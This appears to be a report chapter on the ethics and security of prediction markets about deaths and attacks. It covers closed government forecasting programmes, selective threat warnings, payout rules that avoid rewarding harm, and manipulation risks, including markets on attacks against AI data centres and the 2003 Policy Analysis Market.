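Boyd (2026) points out in *What's Wrong with Betting on Death and Destruction?* that a common objection, that gamblers end up hoping for deaths, does not apply to every bet. Someone may bet on a bad hurricane season because they expect one, without wanting it, and someone who bets against nuclear war wins if nobody dies. Boyd instead uses Immanuel Kant's principle that people must not use others merely as a means to an end, which applies to bets in either direction because both treat human lives as material for making money. But the principle also seems to condemn a bet on a basketball game, so Boyd relies on the idea that bets on death show a special callousness. Santa Clara University's *Are We Gambling Away Our Souls* adds that indifference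 can become a habit even in people who never intended it. Establishing that psychological claim would take evidence about actual traders.

The best reply is that a bet's meaning depends on its purpose. Epidemiologists and insurers forecast deaths every day, and nobody thinks they are callous, because their work helps to prevent deaths or support the bereaved. Running a market whose prices helped officials stop an attack would show concern for the possible victims. Sandel leaves room for this reply when he discusses investors who bought life insurance policies from people dying of AIDS. The investors made more money the sooner the sellers died, but the sellers got cash when they badly needed it. Sandel concludes that deciding whether to allow the trade requires weighing that good against the moral damage.

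The reply therefore works only where the benefit is real. Polymarket let people bet on whether a nuclear bomb would go off and took the contract down after they had staked more than $800,000, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The piece calls such betting repugnant in itself. Supporters of that contract would need to show that someone responsible for preventing nuclear war learned something useful from the price. Kalshi has conceded part of the objection by saying, in The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul*, that it does not allow people to profit from death.

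Boyd would go further and remove contracts on hurricanes, pandemics and measles cases. Banning the questions themselves would deprive public health agencies of useful measles forecasts, but the objection is to the betting. An agency could instead run a prediction poll that pays every forecaster a flat fee. If it offered cash prizes for accuracy, the objection would partly apply again, because a forecaster who predicted a disaster is more likely to win if it happens.

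## The view that hazardous questions belong in closed forecasting

Supporters of closed forecasting think an organiser can usually ask a hazardous question privately instead of dropping it. Vaccine planners, police officers and the security staff of an AI company can use a probability that nobody else sees. Forrest Nelson, an economist who worked on the Policy Analysis Market, took this view of questions about terrorism. In Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?*, he said his group had wanted "a relatively small number of traders with private information", drawn from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence. Hardly anyone else would have known the market existed.

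A small change to the threshold rule covers this option. As before, p is the chance that a question helps attackers more than defenders, B is the gain if it does not, and L is the loss if it does. Let b be the share of the gain that remains when only selected people see the forecast, and let q be the chance that the question leaks. Then

expected value of asking privately = (1 − p) × b × B − p × q × L

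If p is 5% and L is 99 times B, publishing the question has an expected value of 0.95B − 4.95B, a loss of 4B. A closed panel that keeps half the benefit and has a 2% chance of a leak has an expected value of 0.475B − 0.099B, a gain of about 0.38B, so asking privately is better than either publishing or not asking. But if officials ignore the panel and only 5% of the benefit remains, asking privately loses about 0.05B, which is worse than not asking. The argument for closed forecasting therefore depends on whether panels can keep secrets and whether officials act on their forecasts.

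### Government forecasting programmes

The US intelligence agencies opened the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) on their classified network in 2010. Employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could join, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022). They traded in points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

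The evidence that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports is weaker than it looks. Researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted them on the market as questions. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. On average, their estimates were 0.416 away from the outcome (1 or 0), and the market's prices were 0.302 away. However, the analysts had first written down their own forecasts, and their readings of the reports tended to follow those forecasts. Measured by Brier scores, the analysts' own forecasts were not significantly less accurate than the market, so a few analysts working alone may have done about as well as the crowd.

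IARPA meanwhile ran its public forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, had some 2,000 volunteers under Philip Tetlock, according to Axios' *A contest to beat geopolitical "superforecasters"* (2019). The team beat the best existing forecasts by more than 70%, exceeding IARPA's target of 50%, according to *ACE Forecasting*, a US government account of the tournament. Ciocca and colleagues add that the volunteers outperformed the classified market by 25–30%.

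People without clearances beat people with them, which suggests that secret information adds less than insiders assume, though the comparison mixes several causes. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum credited to Oliver mentions the volunteers' pay and the project's formula for combining forecasts as possible explanations, and notes that the winning forecast drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. The type of question also matters, because newspapers carry much of the evidence about wars and elections, whereas the chance of a laboratory breach may depend on facts that only the company's staff know.

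The British government limited who could take part in its forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, but allowed them to use only public information. Since April 2020, civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies have forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan on the site, which The Economist described in *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). A year after the launch, The Economist counted about 200 regular forecasters and 30 to 40 open questions. The site ranks people by accuracy and offers no prize. A leak from such a site could reveal what the government is worried about but would not expose a spy.

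An American counterpart, INFER, opened to the public in February 2022 and later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. INFER (2023) announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would post identical questions about AI, biofuels and the future of the internet and compare the answers. The comparison gives a closed group an outside check, but only on questions that are safe to post publicly.

| Programme | Start | Forecasters | Method |
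|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market | 2010 | US staff and contractors with top-secret clearance | Prediction market in points |
| Good Judgment Project | 2011 | Volunteers from the public | Mostly prediction polls |
| Cosmic Bazaar | 2020 | British officials and some from allied countries | Prediction poll |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 2022 | Anyone | Prediction poll |

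Broad questions about catastrophe can appear even on a public platform with government readers. In late 2025, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative estimated a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major outbreak among people, animals or plants before 2030. The question specifies no pathogen. Supporters of closed forecasting do not object to it, and would move only narrower questions about the same risk into a closed setting.

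### How agencies release a judgement without its basis

Intelligence agencies often need to warn people who are not allowed to see the evidence. Classification lets them share the warning and withhold the evidence. In the United States, officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage its release could do. They mark each paragraph of a report separately, so a conclusion can carry a lower marking than the evidence for it.

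Some agency reports also include a "tearline", below which the author restates the main point for a wider audience without revealing the source or the method of collection. A report that a named informant overheard smugglers discussing a new route might become a statement that smuggling in the region is likely to increase. Local police can act on that statement without learning that the informant exists. A forecasting panel could similarly give hospitals a probability and a recommended precaution without revealing the scenario.

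Standard words for probability help readers understand a judgement when they cannot inspect its basis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets rules for US intelligence analysts, defines "likely" as a 55–80% chance. Ciocca and colleagues think this range is too wide. When they asked officials what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%. In the study of the 41 intelligence reports, 83 of the questions had answers from at least two analysts, and on 22 of those, the analysts' readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

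Such words are even less useful for catastrophes. The directive's lowest term, "almost no chance", covers both a 1% and a 5% risk of disaster, and the directive has no term for anything rarer. One official wanted percentages rounded to the nearest five, which would turn a 2% risk into zero. A panel on rare disasters would do better to publish a range such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30", which shows the uncertainty and which a planner can still use to decide how much to spend.

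### The Lockerbie bombing and the fairness of selective warnings

Closed forecasting gives some people a warning that others do not get. The United States faced this problem in 1988. On 5 December, an anonymous caller told its embassy in Helsinki that a woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt within two weeks. Four days later, the government sent its European embassies a bulletin that the Los Angeles Times' *Text of State Dept. Warning About Possible Bomb Threat* shows was unclassified but marked "For official use only". The embassy in Moscow posted the warning for the city's 2,000 or so Americans, including journalists and contractors. On 21 December, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

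The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990) found little sign that the Moscow notice had made a difference. Only one traveller was known to have changed plans because of it, and nobody from Moscow was on Flight 103. Investigators also concluded that the call was unrelated to the bombing. The commission still objected that warning one group and not others creates the perception of a "double standard". Smith (2024), in *PanAm 103 and Embassy Moscow*, points out that Moscow was the only embassy to make the warning public. The complaint about selective warnings therefore arose from an attempt at openness. In American Diplomacy's *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* (2023), a former member of the embassy's press office takes satisfaction in having helped bring about the law that followed.

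Congress passed that law in November 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Information about threats to civil aviation*, officials may warn selected travellers only if the threat applies to those travellers alone. The law does not require them to publish every threat. They must consider how specific and credible it is, whether they can counter it, whether passengers could protect themselves, and whether a notice would expose intelligence sources. They can also cancel the flight instead of announcing the threat. Similarly, if a private forecast points to a weakness in an AI company's security, the company can repair it without telling anyone.

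The State Department later extended the principle beyond aviation. According to its *Consular Information Program, Messages for U.S. Citizens, and the No Double Standard* (2012), an embassy that warns its own staff of a danger should generally warn other Americans who face it too. It may first share the information with people who can investigate the threat, help counter it or decide who else should know. Embassies should also avoid publishing lists of approved hotels, because attackers might switch to those hotels. A public forecast that ranked some laboratories or buildings as unlikely targets could have the same effect.

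By this standard, a closed forecast is fair when its readers use it to reduce the danger for everyone. Suppose a panel tells health officials that a pandemic has become much more likely. The public benefits if the officials order vaccines for the country, even if it never sees the forecast. But if they buy respirators for their own families and say nothing, they have done what the law forbids in aviation. A panel's rules could require its readers to issue a public warning in general terms once they begin to take precautions for themselves.

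### Designs between open and closed forecasting

An organiser who wants some of the benefits of both approaches can start with a vetted panel. The organiser recruits people with different kinds of knowledge and good forecasting records on safe questions, checks them for conflicts of interest, and agrees with them in advance on what may be shared outside the panel. Panel members write down their first forecasts separately, so that a senior member cannot sway the rest. They then discuss the evidence and revise their forecasts. Someone outside the panel reviews anything meant for release. One panel on biological risk has published its median forecasts in this way.

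The panel can also publish only the total chance that at least one scenario happens, without the reasons or the breakdown. If it gives four scenarios chances of 1%, 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, the total is between 1%, the largest, and 2%, their sum. The exact figure depends on how much the scenarios overlap, so the organiser should ask the panel for the total directly.

Publishing several totals can give away what the organiser meant to hide. If the panel puts the chance of A, B or C at 6% and the chance of A or B at 2%, any reader can work out that C adds four percentage points. Using the same grouping every time prevents this subtraction. A fixed timetable helps too, because attackers would know from an unscheduled update that the panel had just learned something.

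Delayed release keeps the forecast secret until it is less useful to an attacker. The organiser can set a date in advance, such as a year after the question's deadline, or wait for an event such as the repair of a security flaw. Delay suits software better than biology, where a weakness may last for decades. Forecasters may also still guard their words if they know publication will come years later. The Federal Reserve transcripts seem to have discouraged dissent even though they came out about five years after each meeting.

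If a forecast is published after a delay, the public may wonder whether the organiser changed it after the event. A cryptographic commitment removes this doubt. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same string.

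1. The organiser writes the question, the forecast and the date in a file and adds a long random number.
2. The organiser runs the file through the hash function and publishes the resulting string, which does not reveal the contents.
3. Once the danger has passed, the organiser publishes the file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can run the same function on the file and check that the strings match.

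The random number is essential because a forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values. Without it, someone who guessed the wording of the question could try every value and see which one produced the published string.

An organiser could still cheat by committing to a forecast of 5% in one file and 95% in another, then opening only the one that looks better. To prevent this, the organiser can publish a numbered list with one string for each question and have an auditor confirm that no question appears twice. If the organiser later opens 90 files out of 100, outsiders can score those forecasts and see that ten remain secret. The commitment proves what the panel forecast and when, but it doesn't help the public prepare. Its main value is that it lets a closed panel build a record outsiders can check.

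### The costs of a small group

A small panel can be accurate if its members make different mistakes. Suppose all forecasters are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r. For an average of n forecasts, the variance of the error, as a share of one forecaster's, is

r + (1 − r) / n

When the correlation between forecasters' errors, r, is 0.5, averaging the forecasts of a panel of 20 leaves 0.525 of a single forecaster's error variance. A crowd of 2,000 leaves 0.500, so the extra 1,980 people hardly help. If the panel recruits people who think less alike and brings r down to 0.3, its share falls to 0.335, well below the crowd's. But vetting may raise r by selecting people with the same training, employers and sources. One official told Ciocca and colleagues that supposed experts would dominate a classified platform, and that such people are the least likely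 to foresee a sudden break with the past.

Outsiders also can't check a closed panel's work for errors. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, outside readers found problems in the published report that affected how much its figures could be trusted. A closed panel could hire a second team to look for errors and have its members answer some public questions alongside an open crowd, as Cosmic Bazaar and INFER arranged. If the panel did badly on the public questions, its readers would have reason to doubt its secret forecasts too.

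A small panel makes leaks less likely. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking a question in a given year, independently of the others, a panel of 20 has a 2% chance of a leak. With 4,300 people, the number who forecast on the ICPM, the chance would be about 99% if all of them could read the question. Hazardous questions therefore need a much smaller audience than the ICPM had, as well as secrecy from the public.

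Officials who know these platforms generally want an open one. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, 18 of whom gave a view on whether future platforms should be classified. Nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds, and three wanted only a classified one. One of the three feared that an open platform would cause intelligence leaks. Supporters of open platforms mentioned wider participation and the narrow outlook of people inside the agencies. But they were thinking mainly of geopolitics, so their answers are little evidence on whether to ask the public which pathogen is most dangerous.

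### Whether policymakers used closed forecasts

The ICPM had little effect on intelligence reports. One person interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it existed, or one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. No agency would take permanent responsibility for it. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that running a permanent service was outside its research mission, and the funding ended in 2020.

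Sixty percent of the interviewees attributed this neglect to bureaucratic obstacles, such as the lack of any professional reward for using the forecasts. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% thought too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event has a 20% or 40% chance of happening. Another had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job. Only 8% blamed a lack of transparency about how the forecasts were made.

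Secrecy was probably not the main cause, because the public tournament fared no better. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use forecasts from its prediction polls in a finished report. Still, when officials ignore a public forecast, a journalist or legislator can ask why, which nobody outside the government can do if they have never heard of the forecast.

Cosmic Bazaar grew from 1,300 forecasters in April 2021 to 2,000 by early 2023. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office sought a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions" (Cabinet Office 2024), which suggests that British officials still found the method worthwhile. But participation is a poor measure of influence, and the government has not published an example of a decision that a Cosmic Bazaar forecast changed.

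A closed panel could do more to make officials respond. Sixty percent of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought intelligence analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others warned that analysts would treat this as a formality. Several said that such platforms need a senior official to champion them. Before writing a hazardous question, an organiser can find an official with the power to act and agree with them on what probability would lead them to do so. If the organiser cannot find such an official, the question offers little benefit to justify the risk of a leak.

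## Whether payouts encourage attacks on AI data centres

In October 2026 Iran threatened to attack undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities. The threat was credible because drone strikes had damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March. Polymarket then listed a contract on undersea cables, which connect data centres to users on other continents. Traders bet about $20,000, at prices that implied a 6% chance of the event by 31 October and a 14% chance by the end of the year.

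Those figures might help a cable owner or an insurer, but they came from a contract that would pay its buyers if a disaster happened. Someone could buy at 6 cents, arrange an attack and collect a dollar, which would be outcome manipulation.

Iran's government would not attack a cable for a share of $20,000. The concern is people to whom the payout could matter, such as a criminal gang, an employee with a grudge or a trader in debt. Whether they would be tempted depends largely on how much they could win.

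### The attacker's gain

Few people trade on obscure questions, so an operator may subsidise a market with an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described one in which each trader replaces the current probability with a new one. The trader earns the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. Under the logarithmic rule, if the event happens,

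gain = b × ln(new price) − b × ln(old price)

The operator chooses b, which sets the size of the subsidy. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, explain that a larger b means traders need more money to move the price. Because the price cannot rise above 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, a trader who buys from price p and makes the event happen gains at most

maximum gain = b × ln(1/p)

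If b is $1,000 and p is 0.06, the maximum is about $2,800. If p is 0.14, it is about $1,970, because the attack would surprise traders less.

An attacker who moves the price from p to p′ also risks losing b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′)) if the event does not happen. The table shows both amounts for a starting price of 6% and b of $1,000.

| Attacker raises the price to | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
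|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,427 | $226 |
| 50% | $2,120 | $631 |
| 90% | $2,708 | $2,241 |
| 99% | $2,803 | $4,543 |

Most of the gain comes early. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% adds only $95 to the winnings and doubles the possible loss. An attacker who expects to succeed half the time does best by stopping at 50%, for an expected profit of 0.5 × $2,120 − 0.5 × $631, or about $745. If the attacker also has a 10% chance of going to prison and would pay $100,000 to avoid it, that risk costs them $10,000, far more than the expected profit.

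The formula covers one uninterrupted rise in the price. If other traders think the price is too high and push it back to 6%, the attacker can buy again and win a similar amount at their expense. Polymarket instead matches buyers with sellers, so the winnings come from whoever took the other side. If people had staked the whole $20,000 at 6 cents, buyers would have put up $1,200 and sellers $18,800. An attacker who held every contract would have gained that $18,800, which is more than the formula gives but still little money for such a serious crime.

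A trader could gain more in a large market. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a Polymarket contract on a peace deal with Iran stood at $345 million in June 2026. If one trader could decide the outcome and had bet against 1% of that money, the trader would gain $3.45 million. Under Hanson's rule, a market starting at 6% would offer the same gain only if b were about $1.2 million.

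The cable contract was therefore too small to give most people a reason to attack, but it might not have stayed small. People tend to bet more when a threat is in the news. By May 2026, traders had bet more than $1 billion that year on military decisions and outcomes on Polymarket, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026). An operator who approves a question because hardly anyone is betting on it would have to reconsider that decision as betting grows.

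### Betting against the target's shares

An attacker can profit without a prediction market by short-selling the target's shares, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back for less after the attack. They can also buy put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Supporters of prediction markets often argue that because the stock market offers these bets on a far larger scale, a small event contract adds little temptation.

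This is a good argument about the amount of money available, but it overlooks how hard it would be for an attacker to profit from shares. Many AI data centres belong to companies so large that losing one building would barely affect their value. If the shares fell by 1%, someone who had sold $1 million of them short would gain $10,000. Put options can multiply the gain, but they expire worthless if the price does not fall far enough in time. An attacker would therefore have to both damage the building and predict how investors will react.

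An event contract removes the second problem because it pays out if the attack happens, whatever the shares do. A person who spends $1,000 on contracts that cost 6 cents and pay $1 gains about $15,700 if the attack happens. Other traders must be willing to put up that $15,700, so a thin market protects against this kind of attack.

### People who attacked for trading profits

On 11 April 2017 a man set off three bombs beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, injuring a player and a police officer. He had taken out a five-figure loan to buy options that would pay if the club's shares fell, and he left letters that blamed Islamists. Federal prosecutors concluded that he had acted "solely because of financial interests", according to DW's *Dortmund police take over soccer bus attack probe* (2017).

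Prosecutors valued the options at about €44,000, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV, and the football website Goal gives the same figure. DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018) reports that the attacker allegedly stood to gain more than half a million euros. He told the court he had hoped for a few tens of thousands, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. The shares rose after the attack, though some accounts describe a brief fall first. The court found him guilty of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

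A case from 2002 is closer to an attack on a data centre. Roger Duronio, who worked on computer systems for the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, planted destructive code on about 1,000 of the company's machines. He had spent about $20,000 on options that would pay if shares in the brokerage's parent company fell. The code caused about $3 million in damage, but the share price held up, and Duronio went to prison.

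Some people will clearly commit serious crimes for sums that a medium-sized prediction market could pay. Both men failed to profit because investors did not react as they had hoped, but a contract on whether a bomb would go off near the bus, or whether the brokerage's computers would fail, would have paid them. Both cases also undermine the argument that people won't attack because it makes no financial sense, since the attackers seem to have misjudged the risk of prison or ignored it.

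The trading records helped to catch the Dortmund bomber. Bank employees noticed his unusual purchase, suspected money laundering and told the authorities, who arrested him ten days after the attack. A platform that lets people trade without proving who they are would make such attackers harder to catch. Nobody knows how many similar attempts to profit from an attack have gone unnoticed.

The evidence is much weaker for the two best-known suspicions about trading before terrorist attacks. In the days before 11 September 2001, traders bought unusual numbers of put options on the two airlines whose planes al-Qaeda hijacked. The 9/11 Commission found that one American institutional investor, with no conceivable ties to al-Qaeda, had bought 95% of the United Airlines puts on 6 September. The same investor bought 115,000 American Airlines shares four days later, which makes no sense for someone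 who expected the attack. The economist Allen Poteshman later found that put buying had been unusual by historical standards. Unusual volume is a reason to investigate, but the commission's evidence is stronger because investigators examined who had made the trades.

The law professors Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts raised a similar suspicion in *Trading on Terror?* (2023). They found a surge in short-selling of a fund of Israeli shares on 2 October 2023, five days before Hamas attacked Israel. They also estimated that short-sellers of one Israeli bank had made billions of shekels, but corrected this after the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange pointed out that they had mistaken agorot for shekels, which made the estimate a hundred times too high. The surge in the fund remains unexplained, but Jackson and Mitts did not identify the traders.

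Even if they were right, it would only mean that somebody profited from knowing about an attack that Hamas would have carried out anyway. Advance knowledge is also the likelier explanation for well-timed bets on military strikes. Profiting from leaked secrets is a serious problem, but it isn't evidence that payouts cause attacks.

### Tampering with the evidence that settles a bet

Traders who cannot influence an event may still be able to alter the record used to settle bets on it. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a criminal complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Brief jumps in the sensor's readings had helped settle Polymarket bets on the day's highest temperature. A month earlier Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel, reported that Polymarket traders had threatened to kill him unless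 he changed a story about an Iranian missile. His account of where the missile landed affected the result of a bet.

These cases are better evidence than the Dortmund bombing because the money came from event contracts. They suggest that a contract on a data centre would first endanger the people and instruments named in its resolution criteria. If the rule relied on one journalist's report or one company's public statement, a trader could far more easily threaten the journalist or forge the statement than attack the data centre. Requiring several independent sources makes this harder but can cause disputes when the sources disagree.

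A contract's wording can also cause problems. Dina reports that the $345 million contract ended in a dispute because it required a "permanent" peace deal and the two sides had reached an interim agreement. A contract on an attack would raise similar disputes about cause. Accidents damage undersea cables every year, and investigators can take months to decide whether a break was deliberate. If the contract paid for any break, it would reward people for causing one that looked like an accident.

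### Payments that do not reward harm

An organiser can change the payments so that nobody gains from causing the event. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call such a method principal-aligned, where the principal is whoever pays for the forecasts. They identified every proper scoring rule with this property. They also found that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned method may in the worst case cost the organiser about n times as much as an ordinary one.

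Suppose an organiser pays each forecaster $100 × (1 − Brier score) for a question about an attack. Two forecasters would receive the following payments.

| Forecast | Attack | No attack | No attack, with a $100 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.96 | $99.96 | $199.96 |
| 90% | $99.00 | $19.00 | $119.00 |

Without the bonus, the forecaster who said 90% is $80 better off if there is an attack. If the organiser pays everyone an extra $100 when there is no attack, that forecaster is $20 worse off after an attack. The rule still rewards honesty, because the bonus does not depend on the forecast. But with 1,000 forecasters, the bonus would cost the organiser $100,000 if there is no attack, which is the most likely outcome.

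Hanson's market avoids most of that expense because it pays each trader only for moving the previous trader's estimate. The operator's total cost depends on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. If the market starts at 50%, ends near 100% and has a liquidity parameter b of $1,000, the operator loses about $693. However, this leaves no money for a bonus large enough to protect against every trader.

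Even ordinary payment by Brier score gives an attacker little reason to act. If a perfect forecast earns $100 and the chance of an attack is 2%, an honest forecaster expects to earn $98.04. Someone who forecasts 100% and makes certain of the attack earns $100, which is $1.96 more. The incentive is much larger if the organiser divides one large prize according to relative performance, because an attacker who forecast 95% when everyone else forecast 2% could take most of the prize. A prediction poll on attacks should therefore pay each person either a flat fee or a small amount that does not depend on how others perform.

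Another approach is to limit each person's stake. Suppose an employee would lose $10,000 in pay if someone attacked the data centre where they work. The market operator could let them hold contracts that pay up to $5,000 after an attack, because they would still be at least $5,000 worse off. The operator would have to know who the traders are and what else they stand to gain or lose. A person with several anonymous accounts could easily get around the limit.

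### When several traders can influence the result

Prices can also become uninformative when people who control an outcome can bet on it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a private clue. Alice trades first with an automated market maker whose price starts at 50%, and Bob may or may not trade after her. Both then vote, and the contract pays the average of their votes, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0.

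Once Alice has raised the price above 50%, she profits by voting "yes" whatever her clue suggests. Under the logarithmic rule, if she stops at 80% or below, she leaves Bob enough profit that he does best by raising the price to 100% and voting "yes" too. If she goes higher, he gains more by pushing the price back to 50% and voting "no". So if Alice expects Bob to trade and thinks his clue favours "yes", she sets the price at exactly 80%. With b at $1,000, she gains $470 and he gains $223.

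An outsider who sees a price of 80% learns very little, because Alice would choose that price whether she was almost certain about Bob's clue or barely leaned one way. Her price reflects her real expectation only if Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market. In one example with a quadratic scoring rule, the chance that he stays out has to be above about 95%.

The model fits two managers who decide whether a data centre opens on time much better than it fits an attack. Alice and Bob can vote without effort or risk, whereas an attack is difficult and may lead to prison. The model therefore gives little reason to expect traders to sabotage data centres, but it does give a market operator reason to exclude people who can decide the result, even if they would never break the law.

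### False prices

Price manipulation is trading to move a market's price away from what the evidence supports. An attacker might lower the price before an attack so that guards relax, or raise the price for an attack on one site to draw attention away from another. In 2003 the economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation of the Policy Analysis Market could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

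Moving the market price can be much cheaper than an attack. In a market with a liquidity parameter b of $1,000, a trader could raise the price from 6% to 11% by risking only $55. A trader who lowered it from 6% to 1% would lose $1,792 if the event then happened. Both amounts would be negligible to a state planning a military strike.

Economists long expected other traders to quickly undo trades meant to mislead a market, since a false price gives them a chance to profit. Hanson made this argument about the 2003 market in Reason magazine. He said that company heads and presidents already try to mislead financial markets, and that over time they lose money to people with better information.

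In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five points or left it alone in each of 817 markets on Manifold. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but an effect was still visible at the end. Markets recovered better if they had more traders and comments, or if another platform offered a forecast on the same question.

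Manifold's main currency is play money, so traders may have had less reason to correct mistakes. But Rasooly and Rozzi got broadly similar results in a smaller follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They suggest that the price changes they caused lasted because five percentage points looked plausible, and that a much larger change might have convinced nobody. For a rare disaster, five points is a large change, enough to raise a forecast from 2% to 7%. A thinly traded market on an attack is therefore a poor guide for guards unless they can compare it with another forecast.

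Polls can produce false forecasts too. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, studied forecasters who care about the decision that follows from their answers. For example, a security contractor might exaggerate the risk to a data centre in order to sell more guards. If spending rises in proportion to the average forecast, the worst-case distortion under their best payment scheme is roughly proportional to

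(outside interests ÷ payment budget) × (responsiveness² ÷ number of forecasters)

Responsiveness is how much the spending changes when the average forecast changes. Halving responsiveness cuts the distortion to a quarter, and doubling the number of forecasters halves the distortion. No finite budget removes the distortion when forecasters have their own interests in the decision, though a large enough budget can make bribing them unprofitable for an outsider. A government should therefore avoid tying its protection of data centres too closely to any single forecast.

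Some people see a benefit in an attacker's trades, which might reveal the attack in advance. An article in Reason defending the 2003 market described the payouts as "bribing them to tell us what they are going to do". An attacker who raised the price from 6% to 50% would attract attention. But officials could not tell that trade from an attempt to mislead them, and the attacker could wait until the last moment to trade. The Dortmund bomber bought options on the day of the attack, which would have left the police only a few hours to act.

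### Assassination markets

An assassination market is a prediction market designed to pay for a killing. In a version that Jim Bell, an American engineer, proposed in the 1990s, people contribute to a prize for whoever correctly predicts the date of a named person's death. The killer can predict the date best because they choose it, and the contributors never have to hire anyone or learn who collects the money.

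Users of Augur, a prediction market that runs on shared software with no central operator, have listed contracts on people's deaths. According to a Reason article about these contracts, Hanson thinks the history of short-selling suggests that people exaggerate the danger of foul play in prediction markets. That history is reassuring about ordinary traders, most of whom want to profit from an event without causing it, but less so about a market whose funders want the event to happen.

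The same arrangement could arise in an ordinary contract on a data centre. Someone who wanted an attack could stake $1 million on "no" at 94 cents. If nothing happened, they would profit by about $64,000. If somebody attacked, the $1 million would go to whoever held the "yes" contracts. To an observer, this person would look the same as a trader who thought the building was safe.

The operator therefore cannot rely on judging traders' motives. Limiting each account's stake helps only if people cannot open several accounts. Limiting the total money in the contract works even when every account is anonymous, because it caps what an attacker can win there.

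## What cancelled markets show, from 2003 to 2026

In July 2003 the US Department of Defense cancelled the Policy Analysis Market before anyone had traded. In 2026 Polymarket removed contracts on nuclear explosions and on missing American pilots, and Kalshi had to defend how it settled a contract on Iran's supreme leader. Critics objected strongly in every case. These cases show how much evidence of harm the critics had, what information was lost with the contracts, and whether people could still forecast the same events on sites that do not take bets.

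### The plan for the Policy Analysis Market

The project came from DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, which began funding work on prediction markets in 2001. In *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, Hanson paraphrases DARPA's first request to contractors as "show us it works for problems we care about". Net Exchange, a small San Diego company, won one of the first two contracts, and Hanson helped design its market. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, was to judge afterwards how much instability each country had suffered.

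The market would have covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and quarter, traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement. They would also have forecast broader figures, such as world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. In total, there would have been about a hundred basic contracts.

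The designers cared most about combinations of events. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, told MSNBC (2003) that a trader could ask for a price on Syria's civil stability conditional on increased American involvement there. The project's website illustrated this with invented prices for two events. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces the example.

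| | Iraq's government survives a month of war | Iraq's government does not survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy does not fall | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

In this example, the monarchy has a 35% chance of falling. If Iraq's government survives the first month, that chance is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. If the government falls within the month, it is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. An official planning a war could learn more from this difference than from the 35% alone, although the difference would not prove that one event causes the other.

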